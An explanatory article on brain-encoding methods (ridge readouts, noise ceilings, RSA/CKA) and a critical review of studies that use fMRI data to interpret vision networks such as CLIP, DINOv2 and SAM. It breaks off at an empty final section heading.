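# What brain-encoding comparisons can show about representations in vision networks

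## How network activations are fitted to brain responses, and what is inferred

A vision network is an artificial neural network that computes an output from an image, usually a label for the object in it. It consists of layers of simple units. For a given image, each unit produces one number, its activation, and the activations of one layer serve as input to the next. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network labels most images correctly. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle layers should respond to, and a field of research tries to work this out after training.

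In humans and monkeys, signals from the eyes reach the cortex in an area called V1, where neurons respond to edges at particular places and angles. The signals then pass through intermediate stages such as V4 and, in monkeys, arrive at the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects. One late region of the human brain, the fusiform face area (FFA), responds strongly to faces. Neuroscientists call this route through the cortex the ventral visual stream.

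In a brain-encoding comparison, researchers show the same images to a network and to a person or an animal, and test how well the network's activations predict the recorded brain responses. According to xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?*, an essay on a neuroscience blog, two groups established this approach in 2014. Yamins, in DiCarlo's laboratory, compared networks with the firing of single neurons, and Khaligh-Razavi, in Kriegeskorte's laboratory, compared them with human brain scans. Both groups concluded that networks trained on images have representations similar to those of the ventral stream.

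Neuroscientists developed brain-encoding comparisons to learn about the brain. Some studies now use them to learn about the network instead, taking good prediction as a sign of what it has learned, such as that a layer encodes faces or that its features are those of a visual area. Whether the method supports such conclusions depends on how the fit and the test work.

### Recording, fitting and scoring

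A person or monkey views a set of images, typically photographs. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scanner records a signal that depends on blood oxygen in each of thousands of small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, and software reduces the signal that follows each image to one number per voxel. When electrodes record from neurons in a monkey's brain, the number is usually a count of a neuron's spikes in a short window after the image appears. The results form a table, Y, with one row per image and one column per voxel or neuron.

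The researchers then run the same images through the network and store the activations of one layer in a second table, X, with one row per image and one column per unit. X has the same number of rows as Y but a different number of columns, and no column of X corresponds to a particular column of Y. The researchers therefore relate the tables with an encoding model, a function fitted to predict the recorded responses to an image from a description of that image, here the layer's activations. In most studies the function is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations, with separate weights for each voxel.

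Ridge regression is the common way to find the weights, as Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, note in their survey of the field. For one voxel it solves

ŵ = argmin over w of ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the column of the voxel's responses to the training images, X holds the activations to the same images, and w is the list of weights, one per unit. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by λ, a number of zero or more that the researcher chooses. If both tables have a mean of zero in each column, the solution is

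ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix.

The penalty is needed because a layer may have tens of thousands of units, while even a large experiment shows one person only about ten thousand images. With more weights than images, countless sets of weights can reproduce the training responses exactly, including the measurement noise. The penalty favours small weights, which makes the fit to the training images less accurate. For a single unit, the formula reduces to xᵀy / (xᵀx + λ). If xᵀy is 50 and xᵀx is 100, the weight is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 when λ is 100. As λ grows very large, all weights approach zero, and the prediction for every image approaches the voxel's average response. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes the same penalty as a prior assumption that the weights come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero.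 This assumption favours some features over others, because features that need larger weights to contribute to the prediction are penalised more.

The researcher still has to choose λ and the layer, and should do so using only the training images, usually by cross-validation. For example, the researcher divides the training images into five parts, fits the weights on four, predicts the responses to the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. The researcher then takes the combination of layer and λ with the best average score and refits its weights on all the training images. Twelve layers and ten values of λ give 120 combinations. If the researcher chose among them by their scores on the final test images, part of the best score would be luck, and the published figure would be too high.

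After fitting the weights, the researcher tests them on images that were held out of the fit. The weights convert the network's activations to these images into predicted responses, and the researcher correlates predicted with measured responses across images, separately for each voxel. The layer's neural predictivity for a brain area is a summary of these correlations, often the median over the area's voxels.

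Success on held-out images rules out two trivial explanations for a good fit. The first is that the weights fit noise in the training responses. That noise does not recur in the responses to new images, so fitting it does not improve predictions for them. The second is memorisation, in which a readout with enough weights in effect stores an answer for each training image. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a linear classifier trained on retinal responses to a fixed set of cat and dog photographs. It could learn to sort those photographs, and would still sort them correctly from new recordings, but it would fail on photographs of other cats and dogs because the retinal code does not linearly separate the two categories.

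A readout may predict responses to new recordings of the same images, new images from the same population, or images from a different population, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas hold that a claim can extend only as far as the predictions have generalised. The usual held-out test draws its images at random from the same pool as the training images. If faces in that pool nearly always appear with bodies and tend to be near the middle of the frame, the same will be true of the test images, and a readout that relies on bodies or position will score about as well as one that relies on faces. Out-of-distribution images, which differ in kind from the training images, could distinguish these readouts, but the standard procedure does not include them.

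Researchers normally fit the weights to each person's brain separately, which uses fine patterns specific to that person. Good prediction within a few brains supports claims about other images, but not, by itself, claims about other people.

### The noise ceiling

No model can predict a voxel's responses perfectly, because its responses to the same image vary between presentations. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this variation. Estimating it requires presenting images more than once.

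Suppose that an experiment shows every test image several times. The researcher averages half of the repeats of each image, averages the other half, and correlates the two sets of averages across images. Let this split-half reliability be 0.5. It understates the quality of the data, since the final analysis uses the average of all the repeats, which is less noisy than either half. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for the doubling:

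2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.667

Two-thirds of the variance in the fully averaged responses is therefore signal, meaning variation that the images cause and that recurs when they are repeated. A perfect model would predict exactly this signal, but because the measured responses also contain noise, its predictions would correlate with them at only √0.667 = 0.816, the square root of the reliability.

If a network layer reaches a raw correlation of 0.60 on the held-out images, dividing by the ceiling of 0.816 gives 0.735. Squaring that gives 0.54, so the readout accounts for 54% of the explainable variance. Published scores come in all three forms, so 0.60, 0.735 and 0.54 can be the same result.

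The ceiling differs greatly between datasets. *A massive 7T fMRI dataset* (Allen et al., 2022) describes the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a large collection of human fMRI recordings, and reports a ceiling of 36% of the variance for a typical voxel in visual cortex, after averaging three presentations of each image. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.60. The raw score that leaves 46% of the explainable variance unaccounted for in the example above would be a perfect score for the typical NSD voxel. With a single presentation instead of an average of three, the ceiling would drop to about 16% of the variance, or a correlation of 0.40, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

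A noise ceiling also depends on how the measurements are processed, so it is not a fixed property of a brain area. Allen and colleagues estimated responses from the same scans using three increasingly sophisticated methods. The simplest assumed a standard time course for the blood signal, while the most sophisticated used a separate time course for each voxel, removed noise and applied a ridge penalty. The noise ceilings rose steeply from the simplest method to the most sophisticated.

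The noise ceiling estimate depends on what counts as noise. *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network*, an fMRI study of V1 to V3, uses a common method that assumes the recorded signal is the true response plus zero-mean Gaussian noise. Attention, arousal and memory can also change the response from one showing of a picture to the next. The NSD participants had to report whether they had seen each picture before, and in several of them Allen and colleagues found that responses to remembered and new pictures differed across nearly the whole cortex. The ceiling calculation counts any such change as noise, though it may be real, systematic brain activity.

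*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes judging models against the variability between individual humans or animals. This comparison indicates whether a network differs from a brain by more than brains differ from each other, whereas the repeat-based ceiling is an indication of how much of one brain's response is predictable at all. A model could do well on one standard and poorly on the other.

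### The main sources of data

The NSD contains responses to 70,566 distinct photographs, more than ten times as many as similar fMRI datasets had when it was released. Eight participants each completed 30 to 40 sessions over a year in a 7-tesla scanner, which has about twice the field strength of an ordinary research scanner. Each participant viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs for three seconds at a time, and the design called for showing each one three times. The photographs come from Microsoft's COCO collection, which includes labels and outlines for the objects in them.

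The design suits a split into training and test images. Each of the eight participants was meant to see 9,000 photographs that no other participant saw and 1,000 that all of them shared. Allen and colleagues fitted their own encoding models on up to 9,000 images per participant and validated them on up to 1,000. Four participants could not complete all the sessions, so only 515 of the shared images were seen the full three times by all eight.

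Later studies handle the gap differently. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* keeps every shared image that a participant saw at least once, or 907 to 1,000 images per person. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* keeps only the four participants who finished. Two papers that report NSD scores may therefore use different participants and images. In either case, the shared images are a random sample from the same pool as the rest, so they test a model only within that population of images, even though Allen and colleagues replaced near-duplicates.

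Other experiments divide their scanning time differently. The study of V1 to V3 mentioned above used a dataset in which five participants saw 1,200 training images once each and 50 test images 35 times each. This design makes the test responses very reliable, but the test set is too small to cover much of the variety in natural photographs.

Brain-Score is a benchmarking platform that draws on many datasets. In *Brain-Score* (2018), Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues began by asking whether networks were becoming more or less brain-like as they evolved. *Brain-Like Object Recognition* (2019) describes the platform as a composite of neural and behavioural benchmarks for models of the primate ventral stream, and uses it to guide the design of a new network.

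BERG's *brainscore vision*, the documentation for a software package that simulates brain responses, describes each Brain-Score benchmark as a neural dataset combined with an evaluation protocol. Separate benchmarks cover different brain regions, species and recording methods, and each benchmark's protocol sets its own split between training and test images. People who submit a network also name the layer that best predicts each brain region. BERG supports hundreds of the submitted networks. It fits its readouts from the named layers with partial least squares, a method related to ridge regression that compresses the activations into a few weighted sums and predicts the responses from them.

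The procedure has become easy to run, but interpreting the resulting score takes much more work. With a 2026 course toolkit from Stanford, users can specify a network, a layer, a metric such as ridge regression, and a benchmark for macaque V1, V4 or IT in one command.

### Comparisons without a fitted readout

Two widely used measures compare a layer with a brain area without fitting weights for each voxel.

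Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how much the network's response patterns differ between the two images in every pair, and does the same for the brain's. The score is the correlation between the two tables of dissimilarities.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) first subtracts each unit's and each voxel's mean response across images. For every pair of images, it then computes the inner product of the two response patterns, which gives one table for the network and one for the brain. The score is the sum of the products of the tables' matching entries, divided by the tables' overall magnitudes. A score of 1 means the tables are proportional to each other.

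RSA and CKA weight each unit in a layer by how strongly it varies. They are stricter in this respect than a fitted readout, which can increase the weight of some units and reduce that of others. They also need less data, but they don't predict the responses of individual voxels. According to xcorr, both regression and RSA are easy to interpret at the extremes, where a brain compared with random numbers scores 0 and a brain compared with itself scores 1. A similarity of 0.5 is much harder to interpret.

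### What encoding models were built to test

Encoding models were originally meant to show what a brain region represents. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) explain the logic in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*. A researcher proposes a set of features, computes them for each image, and fits a linear model that predicts each voxel's response from them. The researcher then tests the predictions on a separate validation set. The set of features is a hypothesis about what the region represents, and accurate prediction supports it.

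In the main example, participants viewed grey-scale natural scenes. The features were the outputs of Gabor wavelets, small striped filters that vary in location, orientation and fineness and imitate what neurons in early visual cortex do. A readout of these outputs predicted responses to new scenes well in early visual areas and less well in later ones. A second analysis of the same recordings used scene-category labels as features. These predicted responses in a different population of voxels, at higher stages of processing. Together, the results support the conclusion that early visual areas of the brain represent something like oriented edges, and later ones something closer to the meaning of the scene.

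This argument depends mostly on comparing sets of features. Naselaris and colleagues describe an ideal model that explains all the explainable variance in a region, and they regard its features as a complete functional description of that region. A score below that ideal means little unless it is compared with another model's score. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "single-model-significance fallacy" for treating one model's better-than-chance predictions as evidence for that model. Even a bad model can predict better than chance, especially if it has many fitted parameters.

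In the NSD paper, Allen and colleagues used readouts from three models to predict brain responses in areas V1 to V4. The models were a set of Gabor filters, a 2012 network called AlexNet that had learned to classify objects, and GNet, a network they trained from scratch only to predict the brain responses. The Gabor filters accounted for a substantial part of the variance. Given enough data, GNet roughly equalled AlexNet, and a version trained on several participants at once did slightly better. Since two networks with different training reached nearly the same score on the same voxels, the score does not identify a single way of computing the responses or a single training objective.

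A network layer can replace the Gabor filters in this scheme and, like them, serve as a hypothesis about the brain. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf and colleagues, 2020) presents networks as hypotheses about neural mechanisms whose predictions neural and behavioural data can falsify. The 2018 Brain-Score paper goes further by assuming that the networks most functionally similar to the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. A prediction score cannot establish this premise, because inferring similar mechanisms from similar responses already assumes it.

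### Four claims about one layer

When researchers use Gabor filters to predict brain responses, they know what the features are and use them to learn about a brain region. To make a claim about a network, they instead treat the region's function as known ("FFA responds to faces") and, if a layer predicts the region's responses well, infer that the layer encodes faces. Oota and colleagues list the interpretation of networks among the benefits that brain datasets offer machine-learning researchers, but most of the research questions in their survey are about the brain.

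Suppose a ridge readout of layer 10 in an object-recognition network predicts FFA responses to held-out photographs with a raw correlation of 0.60, or 0.735 of the ceiling. Under the reversed inference, four distinct claims might follow from this result, and they need different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts about layer 10 | What it needs beyond the held-out score |
|---|---|---|
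| Prediction | A fitted readout predicts FFA responses to photographs of this kind | Nothing, as long as the images stay of this kind |
| Content | The layer carries information about faces | A test in which faces vary independently of bodies, background and position |
| Correspondence | The layer's own features or dimensions match those of FFA | A comparison that limits how freely the fit can remix the units, and that also counts what the layer has and FFA lacks |
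| Use | The network relies on its face information to produce its labels | An intervention that changes this information and alters the labels |

The procedure directly tests only the claim that network activations predict brain responses. Such predictions are useful in themselves, for example for choosing which images to show in the next experiment.

The content claim seems to follow almost automatically, since FFA responds to faces and the readout tracks FFA. Some arithmetic shows how loose the connection can be. Let FFA's noise-free responses correlate at 0.8 with the presence of a face, and let the readout correlate at 0.735 with those same responses. The lowest correlation between the readout and faces that is compatible with both figures is

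0.735 × 0.8 − √((1 − 0.735²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.18

If the first figure were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the correlation could be zero. The true correlation will often be much higher than the minimum, but the encoding score alone is not enough to determine it.

Even a clear correlation with faces may have another source. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a voxel that responds only to faces but can be predicted from descriptors unrelated to faces, because those descriptors capture contexts in which faces tend to occur. Such contexts are common in natural photographs. In the NSD, at least 90% of each participant's images contain two or more of COCO's 80 object categories, and people appear more often than any other category. A researcher who wants to know whether layer 10 carries information about faces can test the layer directly, with a classifier and a controlled set of images. This requires no brain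 data, and the layer's activations can be read without measurement noise.

The main obstacle to the correspondence claim is what Kriegeskorte and Douglas, following the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen, call the feature fallacy, which means treating a model's success as confirmation of its particular features. Suppose a layer has two units with activations a and b, and they are replaced with two units whose activations are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Any weighted sum of the first pair is also a weighted sum of the second, with the same sum of squared weights, so ridge regression makes identical predictions from either pair. Held-out prediction therefore cannot be used to distinguish the pairs, even though one might consist of a unit for faces and a unit for houses, and the other of two units that each respond to a mixture. The fitted weights do not show which features are right either, because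 a unit that carries no information about the response by itself can receive a large weight if it helps to correct for the other units.

Researchers also need to state what counts as a match. xcorr distinguishes three kinds: a one-to-one pairing of units with neurons, a match in the distances between response patterns, and a match that holds after an arbitrary linear transformation. A ridge readout is closest to the third, which is the weakest. It also only predicts brain responses from network activations, not the reverse. If layer 10 contains everything that FFA contains and much more, the readout can ignore the rest with little effect on its score.

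The use claim is about what later layers do with the information. Naselaris and colleagues point out that, in the brain, significant prediction of a region's responses does not prove that behaviour depends on the region. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, information is present if some analyst can extract it, but a representation must also serve to convey that information to later stages that use it. They recommend testing this by experimentally controlling neural activity, which is difficult in a living brain. It is fairly easy in a network, where a researcher can delete or change any part of layer 10 and run the same photographs again. If the labels do not change, the network was not relying on that part to produce them, however well that part predicted FFA.

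## Studies that use brain data to interpret vision networks

Several research groups interpret networks by reversing the inference. When a network's features predict activity in a brain area, these groups use the area's known function to infer what the features represent.

Yang, Gee and Shi (2024) make the fullest case for this approach in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, from the CVPR computer-vision conference. They observe that most studies use networks to explain the brain and set out to do the opposite. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) also start from the premise that scientists understand the brain much better than they understand deep networks.

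Researchers can also use the cortex to compare networks that have no units in common, by placing them on the same map of voxels. Yang and colleagues argue that such maps show differences that a total score hides, because networks with the same architecture and similar brain scores can differ greatly in which layer predicts which area. They also suppose that the brain's hierarchy is a template for efficient and general computation. If so, the first layer of an ideal vision network would match early visual cortex and its last layer high-level regions.

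### How FactorTopy links voxels to a network

Most of the networks in the study are vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches. Each layer holds a list of numbers for each patch, called a local token, and one more list for the whole image, called the class token. Each place in a list is called a channel. With 12 layers, 196 patches and 768 channels, one image produces about 1.8 million numbers, while an NSD participant saw at most 10,000 images. If a readout had a separate weight for each number, the data would do little to show which layer and position a prediction came from.

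FactorTopy, the method of Yang and colleagues, splits this choice into four smaller ones and learns them all by minimising the error in the predicted brain responses. For each voxel:

- a position selector picks a point in the image and reads the local tokens there
- a layer selector gives each layer a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1
- a scale selector sets the balance between the local tokens and the class token
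- a channel selector assigns one weight to each channel, as in an ordinary linear readout.

Channel 5 in one layer has no particular relation to channel 5 in the next. The method therefore first converts every layer into a shared set of channels, using a separate transformation for each layer. The prediction for voxel i is then

vᵢ = Σₗ ωᵢₗ [(1 − αᵢ) localᵢₗ + αᵢ globalₗ]

ŷᵢ = vᵢ · wᵢ + bᵢ

Here localᵢₗ is the converted local token of layer l at the voxel's chosen position, globalₗ is the converted class token, ωᵢₗ is the layer weight, αᵢ is the scale setting, wᵢ holds the channel weights and bᵢ is a constant. A smoothness constraint gives neighbouring voxels similar positions, layers and scales, because nearby parts of the cortex have similar functions.

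The recordings came from three NSD participants. The researchers split 27,750 trials into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and kept all repeats of an image in the same set. They report the share of variance explained in single trials, without correcting for noise, so the scores are low, and their best networks average about 0.13.

In a 2023 preprint of the paper, Yang and colleagues removed the selectors one at a time from a model based on a large version of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions. The full model scored 0.205 in V1. Replacing the position selector with an average over positions reduced this to 0.094, and replacing the layer selector with an average over layers reduced it to 0.181. Removing the smoothness constraint lowered the score across all voxels only slightly, from 0.132 to 0.130, although the constraint made the maps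 look much more certain.

In the extrastriate body area (EBA), a late region that responds to bodies, the full model scored only slightly higher than the version without layer selection (0.175 versus 0.174), and scores varied by about 0.001 between runs. Held-out prediction thus supports the choice of layers in V1 but hardly constrains it in EBA. As another check on the layer weights, the researchers fitted a separate model to the class token of each layer and found that the layer selector's weights matched the scores of these single-layer models.

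### What the maps suggested about CLIP and other networks

Yang and colleagues compared CLIP with a network trained on ImageNet's object labels and with SAM, which was trained to outline objects. They also included DINOv2, MAE and MoCov3, which were trained on images without human labels. For each voxel, they took the best score that any network reached, then measured how far each network fell short of it across a region. In the FFA, the shortfall was 0.005 for CLIP, 0.008 for DINOv2, 0.017 for MAE and 0.056 for SAM.

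The paper concludes that CLIP and DINOv2 are stronger in the face and body regions, and that MAE and SAM are stronger in early visual cortex. Its figures support the claim about face and body regions but not the one about early visual cortex. In V1 the shortfall was 0.032 for CLIP, 0.031 for MAE and 0.037 for SAM, and in V2 and V3 CLIP had the smallest shortfall of all the networks.

The paper also concludes that a network that scores high in a brain region suits tasks related to that region's function. This would be very useful to engineers, but the paper doesn't test the networks on such tasks. Instead, it cites other groups' reports on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that predicts all the regions fairly well. They found that its features help with segmentation and with matching parts of objects between images.

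The researchers also drew more specific interpretations from the layer maps. CLIP's last layer matched EBA on average, which they attribute to captions that mention faces and bodies. The ImageNet network's last layer matched a middle stage of the brain, and they took this to suggest that object labels are more primitive than language. SAM's last layer also matched middle stages, which they read as a sign that outlining objects is a mid-level visual task. These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test any of them separately. The maps also depend partly on whose brain supplied the data. The last layer of the same CLIP network matched the FFA in one participant, while the FFA was missing from the maps of the other two.

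To compare networks by a single number, the researchers define a hierarchy slope. They compute an average depth for each voxel, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. In a 12-layer network, a voxel with a weight of 0.7 on layer 4 and 0.3 on layer 5 has a depth of 0.7 × 3/11 + 0.3 × 4/11 = 0.30. They assign ideal values of 0 to V1, 0.33 to V2 and V3, 0.66 to the occipital place area (a region that responds to scenes), and 1 to EBA. The hierarchy slope is the slope of a line fitted to depth against these ideal values. It is 1 if the layers follow the areas perfectly and 0 if there is no relation.

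The 12-layer CLIP network had a slope of 0.50. On the fitted line, V1 voxels correspond to about layer 5 and EBA voxels to about layer 11. For SAM at the same size, the slope was 0.15, with V1 at about layer 8 and EBA at layer 10. The overall score is not evidence for the order of the layers, because the largest MAE and CLIP networks both scored 0.132 but had slopes of 0.20 and 0.53, respectively.

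According to Yang and colleagues, CLIP becomes more brain-like in its order as it grows, while other networks become less so. Most of the evidence for CLIP comes from varying the amount of training data. Its slope rose from 0.11 with 1.4 million images to 0.32 with 14 million and 0.50 with 140 million, though the last network also divided images into smaller patches. The 24-layer network reached 0.53, but it was also trained on more images (a billion), so the effect of size alone is unknown. Among the other networks, MAE's slope rose from 0.32 to 0.37 between its two smaller sizes, then fell to 0.20 at the largest.

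The researchers also examined the channel weights. They displayed the image regions where the channels that best predict the FFA were most active, and these regions were faces, including fish faces for DINOv2. This is evidence about what the channels represent, and anyone can check it by inspecting the network's own responses. However, the paper gives only example pictures, without an error count or a test that controls for bodies and backgrounds. The channels also belong to the shared set that the method learned, so they do not necessarily function as separate units in the network itself.

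### Brain-like order and forgetting

The most practical conclusion is about fine-tuning, the further training of a trained network on a new task. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned four networks on two small datasets, one of skin lesions and one of satellite photographs, with 50 training images per class, and fitted FactorTopy to the fine-tuned networks. They conclude that networks with a brain-like order suffer less from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys what a network learned before. On the project page for *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, they make the stronger claim that a brain-like hierarchy "predicts fine-tuning robustness".

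The table sets the slopes of the four networks, before fine-tuning, beside their brain scores.

| Network | Hierarchy slope | Original brain score | After skin lesions | After satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| DINOv2 | 0.41 | 0.128 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| MAE | 0.32 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.113 |
| SAM | 0.15 | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.087 |

DINOv2 had the second-highest slope and lost the most, about a third of its score. MAE had a lower slope and lost the least. Across the four networks, the rank correlation between slope and score lost is exactly zero on both datasets, but four networks are too few to rule out a relation.

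A weaker version of the claim fits the results better. In the maps made after fine-tuning, CLIP and MAE kept their layer order, while SAM and DINOv2 largely lost it. CLIP and MAE also kept more of their brain score. However, the order and the score come from the same kind of encoding model, so neither is an independent check on the other.

Another problem is that the researchers measured forgetting only by the drop in brain score. Forgetting usually means that a network gets worse at its earlier task, for example when CLIP can no longer match images with captions. A network could lose information that predicts the brain and still do its old task well, or the reverse. Testing each network on its original task before and after fine-tuning would show whether it had forgotten in the usual sense, without any brain data.

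One result from the same experiment is more encouraging for the approach. After CLIP was trained on a skin-lesion task, which depends on low-level features such as colour and texture, its last layer matched V1. The map shifted as expected from the brain areas' known functions.

### Matching single features to single voxels

A fitted readout can combine channels in any proportion, which weakens any claim about the network's own features. Mao and colleagues tried to avoid this by dispensing with the readout. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Training minimises

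‖Â − A‖² + α‖Z‖₁

where A holds the layer's activations, Â is the reconstruction from the features, Z holds the feature activations, and α sets the strength of the penalty that keeps most of them at zero. Researchers hope that such features are easier to name than a layer's own units, which often respond to several unrelated things.

The team trained a separate autoencoder on ImageNet pictures for each layer of six networks. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer had channels. They then compared every feature with every voxel in nine visual regions of the eight NSD participants. For each comparison, they standardised the feature's activations and the voxel's responses across images and computed their cosine similarity, which is equal to an ordinary correlation when both are standardised. They paired each voxel with its most similar feature.

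Averaged over voxels and participants, the best match from any of the networks had a similarity of 0.24. The average was 0.23 for CLIP's transformer and 0.20 for SAM, and the best single pair in the study reached 0.76. The averages are too high to be explained by chance. A 12-layer network with 768 channels has about 147,000 features to compare with each voxel, and if all of them were random noise, the best would correlate with the voxel at only about 0.05 over 9,000 images. The main text reports similarities only for the images used to choose the pairs, but most of the matches would probably hold on new images.

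It is less clear whether they amount to a correspondence. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of a voxel's variance, roughly a sixth of what is predictable given the typical NSD ceiling of 36%. The features also depend on the autoencoder, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary its size, training method or data. For the matching, they used each feature's value before the step that sets negative values to zero. At that point, a feature is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, with weights set by the autoencoder's training without brain data. This is more restrictive than a fitted readout, but many other sets of weighted sums would also satisfy the restriction.

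To check the matched features' function, the researchers compared them with the weights of fitted encoding models, which they treated as the ground truth about the brain. Agreement averaged 0.50 for MAE and 0.19 for CLIP's transformer, even though the CLIP transformer's features had the most similar activations of all the transformers. Treating fitted weights as ground truth also brings back the problem the method was meant to avoid.

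Their check on content depends less on the brain data. They took the features of CLIP's last layer that best matched the brain regions for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food, then found the pictures in two other image collections that activated these features most. The top five pictures for each feature showed the expected category. These pictures show what a feature responds to most strongly, but not how it responds to other images.

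Mao and colleagues also drew layer maps by assigning each voxel to the layer with its most similar feature. These maps resembled FactorTopy's for CLIP and the ImageNet network (average similarity 0.69 and 0.70) but much less so for MAE and SAM (0.22 for both). FactorTopy leaves MAE's last layer out of the map, while feature matching assigns it to high-level visual cortex. FactorTopy places SAM's last layer at a middle stage, while feature matching places it in early visual cortex and a scene region. One possible reason for the differences is that the autoencoders used for feature matching took only the class token, or for SAM the average of the patches, whereas FactorTopy could use individual patches.

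*BrainMCLIP* (2025), a study of reconstructing images from brain scans, provides some further support in the case of CLIP. It used RSA to compare CLIP's layers with one participant's brain responses. Intermediate layers resembled both low-level and high-level brain regions, and the final layer mainly resembled high-level ones.

The feature-matching study reports hierarchy slopes of 0.87 to 0.94 for all five transformers. These are much higher than FactorTopy's slopes but not comparable with them, because the researchers used two levels (early and high-level) instead of four and replaced the fitted line with a cosine similarity between a voxel's level (0 or 1) and its layer. A high value on this measure is weak evidence of hierarchical order. As the formula is printed, a network in which every voxel matched the same layer would still score 0.71 if half the voxels were high-level.

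Finally, they interpret CLIP's layers as steps in a process. Low-level information dominates the early layers, gives way to scenes and bodies, and returns in the last layers, where the network supposedly rebuilds it. The evidence is the average activity of the matched features at each layer, which describes what changes from layer to layer. Showing that CLIP uses the early information to generate the later kind would require changing the early information and observing the effect.

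### Prototype features between the network and the voxels

In *Prototypes of the Mind*, Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) place a new set of features between a trained network and the brain. They mainly study the brain, but their method also yields claims about network features. They start from the last layers of two DINOv3 networks and a JEPA network, all trained on images without labels.

In the first stage, a small transformer reduces the network's 16 × 16 grid of patch features to an 8 × 8 grid and compares each position with 1,000 learned patterns, called prototypes. It keeps the 128 most similar prototypes at each position and sets the others to zero. The researchers trained this stage on COCO photographs, without brain data, to predict the features of the next patch from the preceding ones. In the second stage, an attention map combines the 64 positions, and a linear readout predicts voxel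 responses from the combined prototype activations.

They fitted the readout to all eight NSD participants and tested it on a held-out tenth of the images. For the DINOv3 transformer, the average correlation over eight regions rose from 0.338 with the original features to 0.394 with the prototypes, which is 70% of the noise ceiling. In the first of the FFA's two parts, it rose from 0.388 to 0.434, compared with 0.489 for an earlier nonlinear model and a noise ceiling of 0.597. In their longer list of twelve regions, prototypes lowered the score for one scene region with two of the three networks.

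Individual prototypes were easy to interpret. Some were most active for faces, others for zebras, kitchens or tennis. The ones with the largest weights for face regions showed faces, and those for body regions showed people playing sport. As controls, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with principal components of the same DINOv3 features and with a standard sparse autoencoder. The components had no clear meanings, and the autoencoder's top features for a face region mixed faces with text. All three sets of features came from the same layer, so whether that layer appears to have a "face feature" depends on how the researcher divides it up, which is an example of the feature fallacy.

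The prototypes with the largest weights for a region support only limited inferences about it. In one participant, the top four reached an average correlation of 0.214, compared with 0.416 for the full set. Those four explain about a quarter of the variance that the full model explains, so showing only them leaves out most of the basis for the prediction.

The other result concerns the visual word form area, a region known for its response to written words. Its top prototypes were largely of food. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because food pictures share dense textures and repeated shapes with strings of letters. A researcher who relied on the region's known function would have wrongly labelled these prototypes as word features. The team found this out only by looking at the pictures that activate them.

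Chen and colleagues also edited images by changing prototype activations and regenerating the picture with an image generator. Removing the face prototypes removed faces and left most of the scene intact, which is good evidence that those prototypes carry information about faces. The edits also raised the responses that the same encoding model predicted for face and body regions, but the team made no new brain recordings. They also did not test whether DINOv3 itself relies on the prototypes. A trained transformer produces the prototypes from DINOv3's output, so they belong to the extended system, and its higher brain score does not show that DINOv3 has the same features inside. Chen and colleagues caution that the prototypes need not correspond to anything the brain implements.

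### The claims and the evidence offered for them

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) describes held-out accuracy as a useful signal for training an encoding model but a poor one for interpreting it. The studies above support this view, since most of their claims about networks go beyond prediction. The table assigns each claim to the closest of the four types.

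| Study | Claim about the network | Type | Validation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | CLIP's features predict face and body regions better than SAM's | Prediction | Held-out trials from three participants |
| Yang and colleagues | Channels that predict the FFA respond to faces | Content | Example pictures |
| Yang and colleagues | CLIP's layers follow the order of the visual areas | Correspondence | Layer weights from the fit, with a single-layer check in the preprint |
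| Yang and colleagues | A high score in a region means the network suits related tasks | Use | No task experiment |
| Yang and colleagues | Networks with brain-like order forget less | Correspondence, extended to later training | Brain scores of four networks before and after fine-tuning |
| Mao and colleagues | Single features respond like single voxels | Correspondence | Similarity on the images used for matching |
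| Mao and colleagues | Features matched to face or food regions respond to those categories | Content | Top pictures from other image collections |
| Mao and colleagues | CLIP turns low-level into high-level information and later rebuilds the former | Use | Average activity by layer, no intervention |
| *BrainMCLIP* | CLIP's final layer resembles high-level areas | Correspondence | RSA in one participant |
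| Chen and colleagues | Prototypes built on DINOv3 or JEPA predict visual regions | Prediction | Held-out images from eight participants |
| Chen and colleagues | Single prototypes represent faces, bodies or scenes | Content | Top pictures, two control methods and edited images |

The claims about prediction have the best support. The claims about content rest mostly on inspecting pictures, and the brain data helped only to choose which features to inspect. None of the claims about use was supported by an intervention on the network.

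### Whether layer order shows how a network computes

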